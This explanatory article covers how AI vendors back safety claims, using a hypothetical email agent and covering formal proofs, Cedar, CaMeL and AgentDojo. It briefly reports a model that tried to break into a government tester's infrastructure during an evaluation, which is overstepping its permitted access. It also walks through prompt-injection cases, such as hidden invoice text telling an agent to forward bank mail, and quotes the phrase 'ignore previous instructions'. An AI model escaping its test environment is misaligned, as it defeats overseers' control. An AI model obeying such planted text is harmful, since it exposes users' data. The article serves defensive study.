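# How AI vendors back up safety and security claims: proofs, tests, audits and disclosure

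## What a safety claim says and what can support it

AI vendors, the companies that develop or sell AI models and products built on them, routinely describe what they sell as safe, secure or protected against a particular attack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "safety" to mean that an AI system works without significant harm, whether from accident or misuse, and "security" to mean that the system, its infrastructure and its users' data are protected against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. A single failure can compromise both, such as when an outsider takes control of an AI product and uses it to do damage.

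Engineers call the work of justifying such statements assurance. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the field's standard vocabulary, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds. Assurance always concerns a particular claim, so a vendor may have many test results but none that support the claim on its website.

### An email agent that "blocks prompt injection"

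Suppose a vendor sells an email agent that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to read a customer's inbox, search attachments, and draft and send replies. The vendor claims on the product page that the agent "blocks prompt injection".

Prompt injection is an attack through the content that the model processes. For example, an outsider sends the customer an ordinary-looking invoice that contains an instruction, in white text on the white page, to forward the latest messages from the bank to an outside address. The customer does not see the instruction, but the model receives it with everything else and may act on it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a similar case in which a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV so that a recruiter's AI system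 will approve it.

Developers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack, because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such boundary. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the customer's request and the stranger's invoice. David C concludes that developers may never fully remove this weakness, and warns buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims to "stop" it. A claim that a product "blocks" the attack means nearly the same thing, so it calls for the same caution.

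### The parts of the claim

ISO/IEC/IEEE define a claim as a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within stated limits, with limited uncertainty, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Common Criteria is a framework through which governments recognise one another's security certificates for IT products. Its general model (2022) adds an exact boundary around the product and a description of the attacker. The newest edition as an international standard is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). Together, these documents give five things to look for in the email vendor's sentence: a property, a system and version, conditions of use, a threat model and a degree of confidence.

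The word "blocks" names the property being claimed, but it could mean several things. A filter might detect the hidden line and withhold the invoice from the model. The model might process the line and not follow it. Or the model might follow it, and a fixed rule might then stop the mail because the address is unknown. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. It is also unclear how much protection the vendor means by "blocks". Under Common Criteria, countering a threat includes making it less likely or limiting the damage, so an engineer could use the word in good faith for a partial reduction while the customer takes it to mean that the attack cannot work.

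The next part of a safety claim is the system it covers. Common Criteria evaluators examine a "target of evaluation", which may be a whole product or a piece of one, and under the framework nobody should present the evaluation of a part as the evaluation of the whole. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) gives the example of a coffee pot with a heating element, where a standard that covers only the cord cannot give confidence in the pot's electrical safety. For the email agent, the system includes the filter, the model, the standing instructions that the vendor gives the model, and the tools the agent can use. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat a test of one component as if it settled the risk of the whole system.

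The version matters because the vendor can replace any of these pieces overnight. The vendor may not even control the most important piece, the model. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all of them depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks of the test, and they want each finding to lapse when its assumptions stop being true. If the vendor names no version, the claim covers every past and future release, including those that nobody has tested.

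Conditions of use are the settings in which the claim holds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that assert safety outright from claims that safety holds only within defined operating boundaries. The email vendor's "blocks prompt injection" is an outright claim, though its evidence may come from a bounded setting, such as English-language mail with a customer who approves every outgoing message. A customer who switches off the approval step has left that setting but couldn't know this from the vendor's claim.

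Some conditions are assumptions that no one checks. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the evaluators accept assumptions about the product's surroundings without testing them. When a component from another company comes without the evidence needed to evaluate it, they treat it as part of the surroundings and assume it works as intended. If the email vendor rents its model from another company, the evaluators could make this assumption about the model, even though it is the component that prompt injection exploits.

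A threat model describes who might attack, with what knowledge and means, and what they are after. Without one, a vendor appears to promise protection against everybody. Common Criteria describes a threat as a harmful action by some agent on something of value, and describes the agent by expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. A criminal who buys the same email agent as the victim and rehearses against it for a month is a much harder adversary than a stranger who copies an attack from a web forum and sends it once. A filter that searches for the phrase "ignore previous instructions" may catch the stranger, but David C points out that there are endless ways to reword an attack to get past it. The vendor also needs to state the attacker's target, because a test of whether attackers can steal mail doesn't show whether they can delete it.

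Advertising drops the degree of confidence more easily than any other part of a safety claim. Suppose the vendor sends its agent 300 emails with hidden instructions and none succeeds. The measured attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal, is zero. The true rate could still be higher, since even at a true rate of 1%, 300 failures in a row would occur about one time in twenty. The test therefore supports, with roughly 95% confidence, the claim that fewer than 1% of such emails succeed, but not the claim that none ever will. At a true rate of 1%, an attacker who sends 100 different emails has about a 63% chance that at least one works. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the 300 test emails are a fair sample of real attacks. These assumptions are generous, because real attackers discard what fails and repeat what works.

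With every part restored, the vendor's claim might run as follows:

> In version 4.2, with the default settings, none of 300 emails containing hidden instructions caused the agent to send a customer's data to an outside address. The emails were in English, and their writers did not know how our filter works. We ran the test in March 2026 and will repeat it whenever we change the model.

The claim would work poorly as advertising, but a buyer can dispute each part of it, for instance by asking whether it also holds in French.

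### The filter and the evidence about the filter

The filter in the email agent is a runtime feature, a protection that acts while the product is in use. Sandboxes, which confine what software can reach, and monitors, which watch for suspicious behaviour, are also runtime features. The 300-email test is evidence. Common Criteria lists requirements for features and evidence separately. Its functional requirements describe what the product does about the threats, and its assurance requirements describe how an evaluator will gain confidence that the product does it. The assurance requirements don't count towards addressing the security problem itself.

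Evidence that a filter is installed does not show that it works. Common Criteria distinguishes controls that are correct, meaning that they do what their makers claim, from controls that are sufficient, meaning that they counter the threats if they do what is claimed. Suppose the email vendor's filter is designed to catch white-on-white text and catches all of it. The filter is correct but not sufficient, because an attacker can defeat it by writing the instruction in small grey type at the foot of a newsletter. If the design would instead catch every attack, but a bug makes the program skip large attachments, the design is sufficient but the program is incorrect.

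The opposite mistake is to treat evidence as protection. The vendor's test harness, the software that sends the 300 emails and scores the results, runs on the vendor's own machines and never handles customers' mail. Deleting it would not change the agent's resistance to attack, and neither would deleting a mathematical proof about the filter. Both can improve protection indirectly, when engineers find a hole and close it, but the customer then relies on the repaired filter.

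Marketing can easily confuse a description of a safety feature with evidence that it works. "Protected by 10,000 adversarial tests" presents a measurement as if it were a protection. "Includes an advanced injection filter, so your inbox is safe" treats the existence of a filter as proof that it works. A vendor could describe the feature accurately by writing, "The agent passes each incoming email through a filter that looks for hidden instructions and withholds the messages it flags." It could then report the evidence separately: "In our March test of version 4.2, the filter missed six of 300 attack emails, and the agent sent no customer data in response to any of the six." This result also shows that something other than the filter prevented the theft in those six cases, and the buyer may want to know what it was.

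Vendors can draw on several kinds of evidence. A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by computer, that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. An offline test harness puts a system through set tasks or attacks and scores the results. Systems in use produce logs and incident records, and a machine can issue an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of what software or model it is running. Outside evaluators may test a model before release, or work temporarily inside the company and review its records and reasoning. A certificate records an outside body's decision that a product or an organisation meets a standard. ISO/IEC/IEEE define evidence as the data to which an argument refers, so a vendor also needs an argument for why the data bear on the claim. That argument can be logically valid and still unsound if a premise is false,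 for example that the version tested in March is the version on sale.

### Who checks, and what they do

NIST, the US standards institute, sorts checkers by their relation to the sale. The first party is generally the supplier, the second is generally the purchaser or user, and the third is an independent body with no interest in the transaction. Governments have a separate role where regulation applies. Carnahan and Phelps note that any of the three parties can carry out a test. They call a supplier's own statement that its product meets a requirement a supplier's declaration of conformity, and use "certification" only for a statement from an independent body. They add that a supplier's declaration generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products.

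For the email agent, the first party is the vendor's security team with its 300 emails. A second party could be a bank considering the agent, which could open a trial account and attack it with mail that resembles its own correspondence. A third party would be a testing laboratory with no stake in the sale. The vendor knows the system best but also gains the most from a good result. The bank knows the conditions in which it would use the agent but sees little of the agent's inner workings. Brundage and colleagues observe that third parties may be free of the vendor's conflict of interest but often lack the access they would need to judge the risk.

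A tester follows a set procedure to measure some characteristic of the product, such as sending the emails and counting the successes. An auditor collects records and other information, compares them with stated requirements, and may also run tests. At the email vendor, an auditor would ask who wrote the 300 emails, whether staff discarded an earlier run with worse results, and whether anyone repeated the test after the last change of model. Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI auditing" only for work in which third parties assess the most capable systems and have deep access to non-public information. They propose graded assurance levels to show how much the auditor had to take on trust.

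An outside check may also show less than a buyer expects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes confirming a developer's own assessment from testing the same claim by other methods. Confirmation can mean rerunning the developer's tests, reviewing whether those tests measure what they should, or following the whole argument from results to conclusion. If a laboratory reruns the email vendor's 300 attacks and again finds no successes, it has shown that the result is repeatable, but not that attackers would write those emails. To address that second question, the laboratory would have to write its own attack emails.

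### Where the evidence is kept

A vendor that has evidence must also decide where to keep it and who may see it. The email vendor's options, from the most open to the emptiest, are roughly these:

- In the product, where customers can inspect a log of the messages that the filter withheld, or try attacks of their own.
- In public code or data. If the vendor releases the 300 emails and the scoring software, anyone can repeat the test, and attackers can study it.
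- In a published report, such as a system card (a vendor's account of a model's tests and safeguards at release). Readers see the results that the vendor chose to include.
- Under a confidentiality agreement. The bank's security staff may read the full test records but may not pass them on.
- In an unredacted version that only an evaluator sees, while the public receives a summary or a copy with passages removed.
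- Nowhere, because the vendor ran no test or kept no record of it.

More public sources are not always more informative. Brundage and colleagues argue that published material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and that readers can seldom tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They also accept that companies have good reason to keep some details confidential, since a full description of a safeguard can help people defeat it. They propose that the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full audit report while everyone else gets a redacted or summarised one. Outsiders would then have to take the evaluator's word for what the missing passages contain.

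Outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping its evidence confidential or has none. Staufer and colleagues searched public documents for information on the 30 agents they studied and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries about safety. Only four of the agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model. The researchers marked missing information "none found" and used "none" only for a confirmed absence. They gave every company four weeks to correct what they had recorded. About a quarter replied in some form, and four sent substantive comments.

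## Formal proofs: what is proved, and about which part of the system

A formal proof can cover every possible email, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas the email vendor's tests covered only 300 emails. The proof can do this because it is based on how the system works instead of on examples. But it applies to a mathematical description of the system, or of one part of it. To judge what a proof adds to a safety claim, a buyer needs to know which part the engineers described and what they assumed about the rest.

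### Proving where the email agent can send mail

Suppose the vendor wants to prove that its agent sends mail only to addresses the user supplied. Its engineers have no practical way to prove this about the language model, which can produce any text at all. Instead they put a small program, a gate, between the language model and the mail server. The language model can only propose a message. The gate compares each recipient with a list of addresses that the user typed in, and discards the message if any recipient is not on the list. The engineers then proceed as follows:

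1. They write a formal model of the gate, a mathematical description of its behaviour, in a language such as Lean, which lets people write programs and prove theorems about them. It contains the list of permitted addresses, A, and the rule for handling a proposed message. The language model appears in it only as a source of arbitrary proposals.
2. They write the specification: for every sequence of proposals, and every message m that the gate sends, recipients(m) ⊆ A. In words, each recipient is on the list.
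3. They state their assumptions. Only the user can add to A, all mail leaves through the gate, and the hardware and operating system work correctly.
4. They prove the specification by induction. Before the first proposal the gate has sent nothing, so the specification holds. If it holds after n proposals, it also holds after the next one, because the gate either discards that message or sends it after finding every recipient in A.
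5. A computer checks the proof. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, explains that one part of Lean searches for a proof and a small independent kernel checks the finished argument. A bug in the search therefore can't make a false theorem pass, provided that the kernel is right.

The proof can be done without knowing anything about the language model or the invoice with the white text. Unlike any number of test emails, it establishes that even an attacker who controls every word the model produces cannot get a message past the gate to an address outside the list.

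### What the proof leaves open

The specification may be wrong, and the computer would still accept the proof. If the engineers define "addresses the user supplied" as everything in the address book, and the agent adds new senders to the address book automatically, an attacker who wrote last week is a permitted recipient. If recipients(m) covers the "To" and "Cc" fields but not "Bcc", the agent can send blind copies to anyone.

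The code may also differ from the formal model. The model might compare whole addresses while the shipped program compares only the part after the @ sign. Or an assumption may fail. If the agent can open web pages, an attacker can get the bank's messages by having it request a web address that contains them. The theorem is still true in that case because the agent has sent no mail.

Finally, the agent can send harmful text to a permitted address. If the user supplied the accountant's address, a hidden instruction could make the agent tell the accountant to pay a criminal's bank account.

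*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) shows how much this last gap can matter. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs that its C code implements its specification and that a program can change only what its permissions cover. Alhindi ran AI agents on it and tested them with AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent everyday tasks in a simulated world and plants an attacker's instructions in the data it reads. When each agent had permission to call only the functions its task needed, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 7%. The kernel refused all 2,095 calls to functions that an agent did not have permission to use. Every attack that still succeeded used permitted functions. About half of these attacks sent money to the attacker through the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill. These results are a best case, because Alhindi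 took each agent's permissions from the benchmark's reference solution to the task.

The seL4 proofs hold only for particular configurations, assume correct hardware and a correct start-up, and do not cover leaks through timing. Alhindi points out that they do not cover the configuration of Alhindi's prototype, a debugging build on emulated hardware. A vendor could truthfully advertise such a product as "built on a formally verified kernel" even though the proofs did not apply to it.

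### Cedar: a proved model and a tested product

Amazon Web Services (AWS) faced the gap between model and code when it built Cedar, an open-source language for authorisation policies. These policies are rules about who may do what in an application. For example, one policy might permit people to do anything with a to-do list they own, and another might forbid interns to create lists. Before a sensitive action, the application sends a request to Cedar's authoriser, which allows the request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does.

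*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes formal models, written in Lean, of three Cedar components: the evaluator, which works out whether a policy applies; the authoriser; and the validator, which checks policies for certain errors before use. The team proved properties of these models. For example, a request is always denied if a "forbid" policy applies to it, and the order of the policies never changes the decision. If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating it never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a user. The models took 1,673 lines and the proofs 5,714.

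Customers run about 15,700 lines of code in Rust, a mainstream programming language, rather than the Lean models. The team considered proving the Rust code correct but judged that the available tools could not handle it. They also considered shipping code generated from Lean, but it would have been hard to debug and maintain. They instead compared the two versions using differential random testing. A program generates millions of random policies, data sets and requests, gives each to both versions, and reports any disagreement. For parts with no Lean model, such as the parser that reads policy text, they used property-based testing, which checks a general rule on random inputs, for example that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy. They ran each test for six hours a day.

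| Method | What it examined | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The Lean models | 4 | The validator could run forever on some inputs |
| Differential random testing | Rust code against the Lean models | 10 | The Rust code accepted a form of IP address that the model rejected |
| Property-based testing | Rust code alone | 11 | The formatter deleted some comments |

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. One was the endless loop in the validator, which the proof work caught but random inputs were very unlikely to trigger. Another was in the Rust evaluator, which mishandled the "in" operation that policies use to check whether a user belongs to a group. The team had a Lean model of the evaluator, but the generator never produced an input on which the two gave different results. In one case where the Rust code and the Lean model did differ,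 the error was in the model, which rejected a valid IP address.

When an application uses Cedar to check whether to allow a request, only the Rust code runs, not the proofs or the random tests. AWS proved properties of a model of Cedar, not of the Rust code itself, and tested extensively that the two match.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) extends the proofs to tools that analyse policies, for example by checking whether two sets of policies allow exactly the same requests. Such a tool turns the question into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that determines whether any case satisfies the formula. The proofs assume that the solver is correct. They took 505 person-hours, compared with 111 for the models they cover. Once this work was done, modelling and verifying five analyses that build on it took one working day. AWS then rewrote the analyses in Rust for production and kept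 the Lean version as the reference for daily random testing.

Cedar was originally only an Amazon project, but the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source software, accepted it in October 2025. In its security documentation, the Cedar project takes responsibility for the validator but leaves users responsible for writing a schema that correctly describes their data. Even a flawless authoriser will enforce a mistaken policy, such as one that lets interns read the payroll.

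### CaMeL: a guarantee inside the running agent

Google DeepMind researchers introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It is a protection designed to provide a guarantee while the agent runs, whereas Cedar's proofs are evidence about a protection.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the mechanism using the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to get the last email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder to that address. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the address, but cannot use any tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Because the address came from an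 email, which a stranger may have written, the interpreter checks a security policy before sending the reminder. If the address is not already trusted, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

According to Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data cannot add a step to the program, though it may determine which branch runs. If the customer asks for a summary of new invoices, the hidden instruction can corrupt the summary but cannot make the agent forward the bank's messages, because the program has no step for sending mail. CaMeL also enforces whatever policies its users set for the data that goes into each tool. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that the agent might repeat a hidden instruction to a human reader, who then acts on it. They add that CaMeL trusts the user's request, and that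 information can leak through indirect signals such as how long a program runs.

"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, notes that nobody has formally verified CaMeL's interpreter. The guarantee follows from the design if the interpreter works as described, but a bug in the interpreter could break it. Cedar's developers at least test their production code against a model whose properties they have proved.

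CaMeL's protection makes the agent less useful. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks, and they attribute many of the failures to a policy that treats all untrusted data as equally dangerous. Unprotected agents fail some tasks too, so that figure overstates the loss of usefulness. Using two language models roughly doubles the number of calls, and Tallam and Miller estimate that an agent could take more than ten seconds to review ten emails. Users also have to write and maintain the policies. Willison worries that people who see too many approval requests will start approving everything. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an extended version of CaMeL with five language models and found that the loss of usefulness tended to be smaller with more capable models.

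The guarantee can also fail for a system of several protected agents, even when it holds for each agent separately. In one demonstration, one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent notifications. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinator never obeyed it, but copied a summary containing it into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

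The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the fix. The formal definition of the guarantee made it possible to identify the flaw behind the 0.2%, which a vendor looking only at the scores might have dismissed as noise.

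### What "99% accuracy" measures

AWS also sells Automated Reasoning checks, which use formal logic at runtime to compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules, such as an airline's refund policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure. All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), an interview with an Amazon scientist, claims that the feature "enables customers to prove correctness" of AI outputs.

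*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues on the Amazon team behind the product, illustrates the method with a park's admission fees. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers no. The system has already used a language model to translate the fee policy into logical rules. It then has three language models translate the question and answer, and passes the result to a solver. The solver finds that the visitor can bring the total to just under $35.34 by buying $15 of park credit for $9, so the chatbot's answer doesn't follow from the policy. Two Claude models that the researchers asked to judge the answer had wrongly accepted it.

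The solver's step is exact, but its result depends on the translations before it. Each rule refers to variables, such as whether it is low season, and a language model has to match everyday wording to those variables. According to AWS's *Prove It Part 2*, the variables' plain-language descriptions are the most important factor in accuracy.

An and colleagues tested the system on 563 questions with answers, three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions. With the strictest setting, under which all three translations must agree, the results were:

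| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers (1,131) | 169 | 962 |
| Answers that were not valid (558) | 10 | 548 |

The paper's main measure, soundness, is one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. Ten of the system's 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, so its soundness was 99.4%. A checker that never approved anything would score 100%. The system approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers (14.9%), and 10 of its 179 approvals (about 5.6%) were wrong. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was about 42%.

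An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can score higher on soundness by withholding approval, and they report the other measures alongside it. They argue that in a regulated business a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong rejection, since the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. This is a sensible design for a safeguard, but it doesn't justify the advertisement. Most readers would take "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" to mean that the product recognises 99 of every 100 correct answers, but in this test it recognised about 15. The 2025 announcement neither defines "accuracy" nor identifies a test, so a buyer can't tell whether the figure refers to soundness or something else.

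The test used policy translations that no person had corrected. In a small case study of an airline's refund rules, people spent several person-hours correcting the translation, which raised the share of valid answers the system approved from 25% to 45.5%. The corrected system approved none of the 18 answers that were not valid, but with so few cases, the true rate of wrong approvals among such answers could be as high as 15%.

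AWS words its technical documentation more carefully than its advertising. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists "no prompt injection protection" as the first limitation. The checks also report problems without blocking anything, and they cover only statements that the policy's variables can express. For instance, they might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether a note is genuine.

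### Certificates for a neural network

The guarantees above concern the software around a language model. Researchers can also prove some properties of a neural network itself, but only with a much narrower specification. Nobody can write a formal specification of "this picture shows a cat", so researchers prove stability instead, meaning that no sufficiently small change to a particular picture will change the network's answer. A cryptographic proof can establish which model ran, but not that the model behaves well.

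Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do this by adding random noise. They make many copies of an image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and let the network classify each copy. The most common answer becomes the answer of a new, "smoothed" classifier. If that answer has a probability of at least p under the noise, with p above one half, then it stays the same for every change to the image smaller than the radius

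R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image. If the model labels 99% of the cloud "cat", the other 1% could all lie beyond a flat boundary on one side. In a Gaussian cloud, that boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, or 1.16 units. If an attacker moves the image less than 1.16 units towards the boundary, the centre of the cloud stays on the "cat" side, so the model still labels more than half of the copies "cat".

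Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate it from samples. If 688 noisy copies all receive the same answer, they can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong.

A radius of 1.16 is also small. A typical colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker spreads a change of that size evenly, each value moves by about 0.003, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 49% of images with a certified radius of 0.5.

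The certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) applies the same procedure to images that attackers have altered, and certifies regions around them where the smoothed classifier always gives the wrong answer.

A certified radius would be of little use for an email agent, because text consists of separate words that can't be changed by small numerical amounts. Engineers could add noise to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, but closeness between those numbers is a poor guide to meaning. "Pay this invoice" and "do not pay this invoice" differ by two words and require opposite actions. Prompt injection can also change the input a lot, because the attacker can add whole paragraphs. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how other kinds of noise can be used to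 certify regions of other shapes, but someone would still have to define a region that contains the attacks and excludes legitimate requests.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose using three components to obtain guarantees about what an AI system does in the world. A world model describes mathematically how actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks whether the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model. They argue that above a certain level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety in this way, much as operators of critical infrastructure must meet high safety standards.

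A formal guarantee can be probabilistic. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and looks for a cautious bound on its probability when the true theory of the world is unknown.

Critics mainly object that the hard part lies in the world model and the specification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach only moves the problem, because developers must now convince others that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what might go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules. Even if they did, Dickson argues, software would struggle to obtain accurate enough data about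 the world to apply them. The objection is older than the programme. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) argues that specifying safe behaviour for an agent in the physical world would require a complete physical model of that world.

The specification for the email agent's gate involves only addresses and a list, both of which a computer can represent completely. Specifying that the agent "never harms the customer" would be harder, because it would require a definition of harm and a prediction of what the accountant will do after reading a message.

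Defenders of the programme reply that it doesn't demand certainty, since a verifier may compute a bound on the probability of harm instead of producing a full proof. They also argue that tests are too weak against powerful adversaries. Alhindi cites an argument by Tegmark and Omohundro that developers who test a limit against known attacks learn little about the attacks a more capable model may find. Attackers have beaten many defences that did well in tests. Some defenders add that, by one of Gödel's theorems, every safety property that holds has a proof.

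The point about adversaries is a good reason to want guarantees, but it doesn't show that anyone can write an adequate world model. Gödel's theorem doesn't show this either, because it concerns what follows from given axioms, and the critics doubt that anyone can supply the right ones. The successes so far fit the critics' view, since the specifications for seL4 and Cedar cover memory, permissions and requests but not harm to people. Proofs can still set firm limits on what an AI system can do, which is valuable when its behaviour is hard to predict.

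### Proofs written by AI

The effort of writing proofs used to be another strong objection. The 2016 paper describes manual proofs as extremely arduous and notes that developers would need new ones for every revision of an agent's software. This objection is now much weaker, because language models can write proofs and a proof checker can verify them no matter who wrote them. *interwhen* (2026) presents a system in which a language model turns the rules of a written policy into a formal specification, writes a Lean program that checks an agent's behaviour against that specification, and proves that the program matches it.

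AI also gives vendors a new reason to use proofs. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an AI agent may write a security policy that passes all existing tests but fails on other inputs after deployment. Google released a tool that lets developers prove properties of such policies for all inputs.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make specifications correct. If a language model misreads a policy and then writes both the specification and the proof, the checker will accept a proof of the wrong rule. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which uses formally verified software to check an agent's tool calls before they run, limits its guarantee to the formal specification and trusted inputs. Pant advises engineers to check what a specification means before generating any code or proof.

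*AutoCedar* (2026) measures the remaining problem. It uses a language model to write Cedar policies and corrects them with feedback from Cedar's verification tools. Given a formal statement of what each policy had to do, the system met it in all 221 tasks. In a separate test of how well it captured people's intentions, its policy was equivalent to the intended one in 89% of 200 cases, compared with 66% when the same language model wrote the policy directly. In the other 22 cases, AutoCedar's policy differed from the intended one on at least one possible request.

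## Offline test harnesses and the limits of their scores

Nobody can prove what the email agent's language model will write, so the vendor must rely on tests for most of the agent's behaviour. An offline test harness often produces a single number, such as an attack success rate of 2%. That number depends on who wrote the attacks, how many tries the attackers had, which settings the testers chose and what the testers counted as a success. For one published defence, changing the attacker raised the rate from 2% to 96%.

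### The parts of a harness

AgentDojo, which Alhindi used to test agents on seL4, is a leading open-source harness for prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated settings: office work, team chat, travel booking and banking. Each setting has a state, meaning the data the agent can read and change, such as an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. The agent works on this data through simulated tools, such as a function that sends an email.

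In AgentDojo, user tasks are ordinary requests, such as "How many appointments do I have today?" Injection tasks are attackers' goals, such as getting the agent to send the user's security code to an outside address. The attack is the wording that tries to make the agent pursue the goal, and researchers can try new wordings without changing the goals. AgentDojo places the attack where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.

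In each test, the harness plants the attack, gives the agent the user's request and lets it call tools until it finishes. Short programs then compare the data before and after the run. One checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and another checks whether the attacker got the security code. Debenedetti and colleagues used programs rather than a language model for scoring because an attack that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model that scores it. Researchers can use a log of the agent's messages and tool calls to see how each result came about.

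These harnesses test the whole agent, so its settings should be reported with the results. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which tests 13 models on AgentDojo, records the exact model identifiers, access dates and number of samples. It also sets the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, to zero.

AgentDojo reports three rates: how often the agent completes user tasks when there is no attack, how often it completes them under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker's goal succeeds. The first two are necessary because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. To help distinguish models that resist an attack from models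 that can't carry it out, AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains.

A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, adds longer tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it also includes helpful instructions from third parties. A defence that makes the agent ignore every instruction in an email would score well against attacks but fail when the user asks the agent to follow the directions in a colleague's email.

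Developers keep the test harness separate from the product so that an agent can empty a simulated bank account without anyone losing money, although some tests have reached real systems by mistake. This separation also lets developers repeat a test from the same starting data. They also have to keep the scorer out of the agent's reach. During one faulty, unsolvable test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, a model tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure by running code on an outside service.

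### What a count of zero supports

Suppose the email vendor expands its test from 300 attacks to 1,000, and again none succeeds. If every attack has the same probability p of succeeding, and the results are independent, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 1,000 test attacks succeeds, the vendor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of such attacks succeed. That still allows up to 3,000 successful attacks in a million attacked sessions. To support a limit of one in a million, the vendor would need about three million attacks without a success.

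Attackers can also raise their chance of success by trying repeatedly. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a success rate of 1% per try, 100 tries give the 63% chance mentioned earlier.

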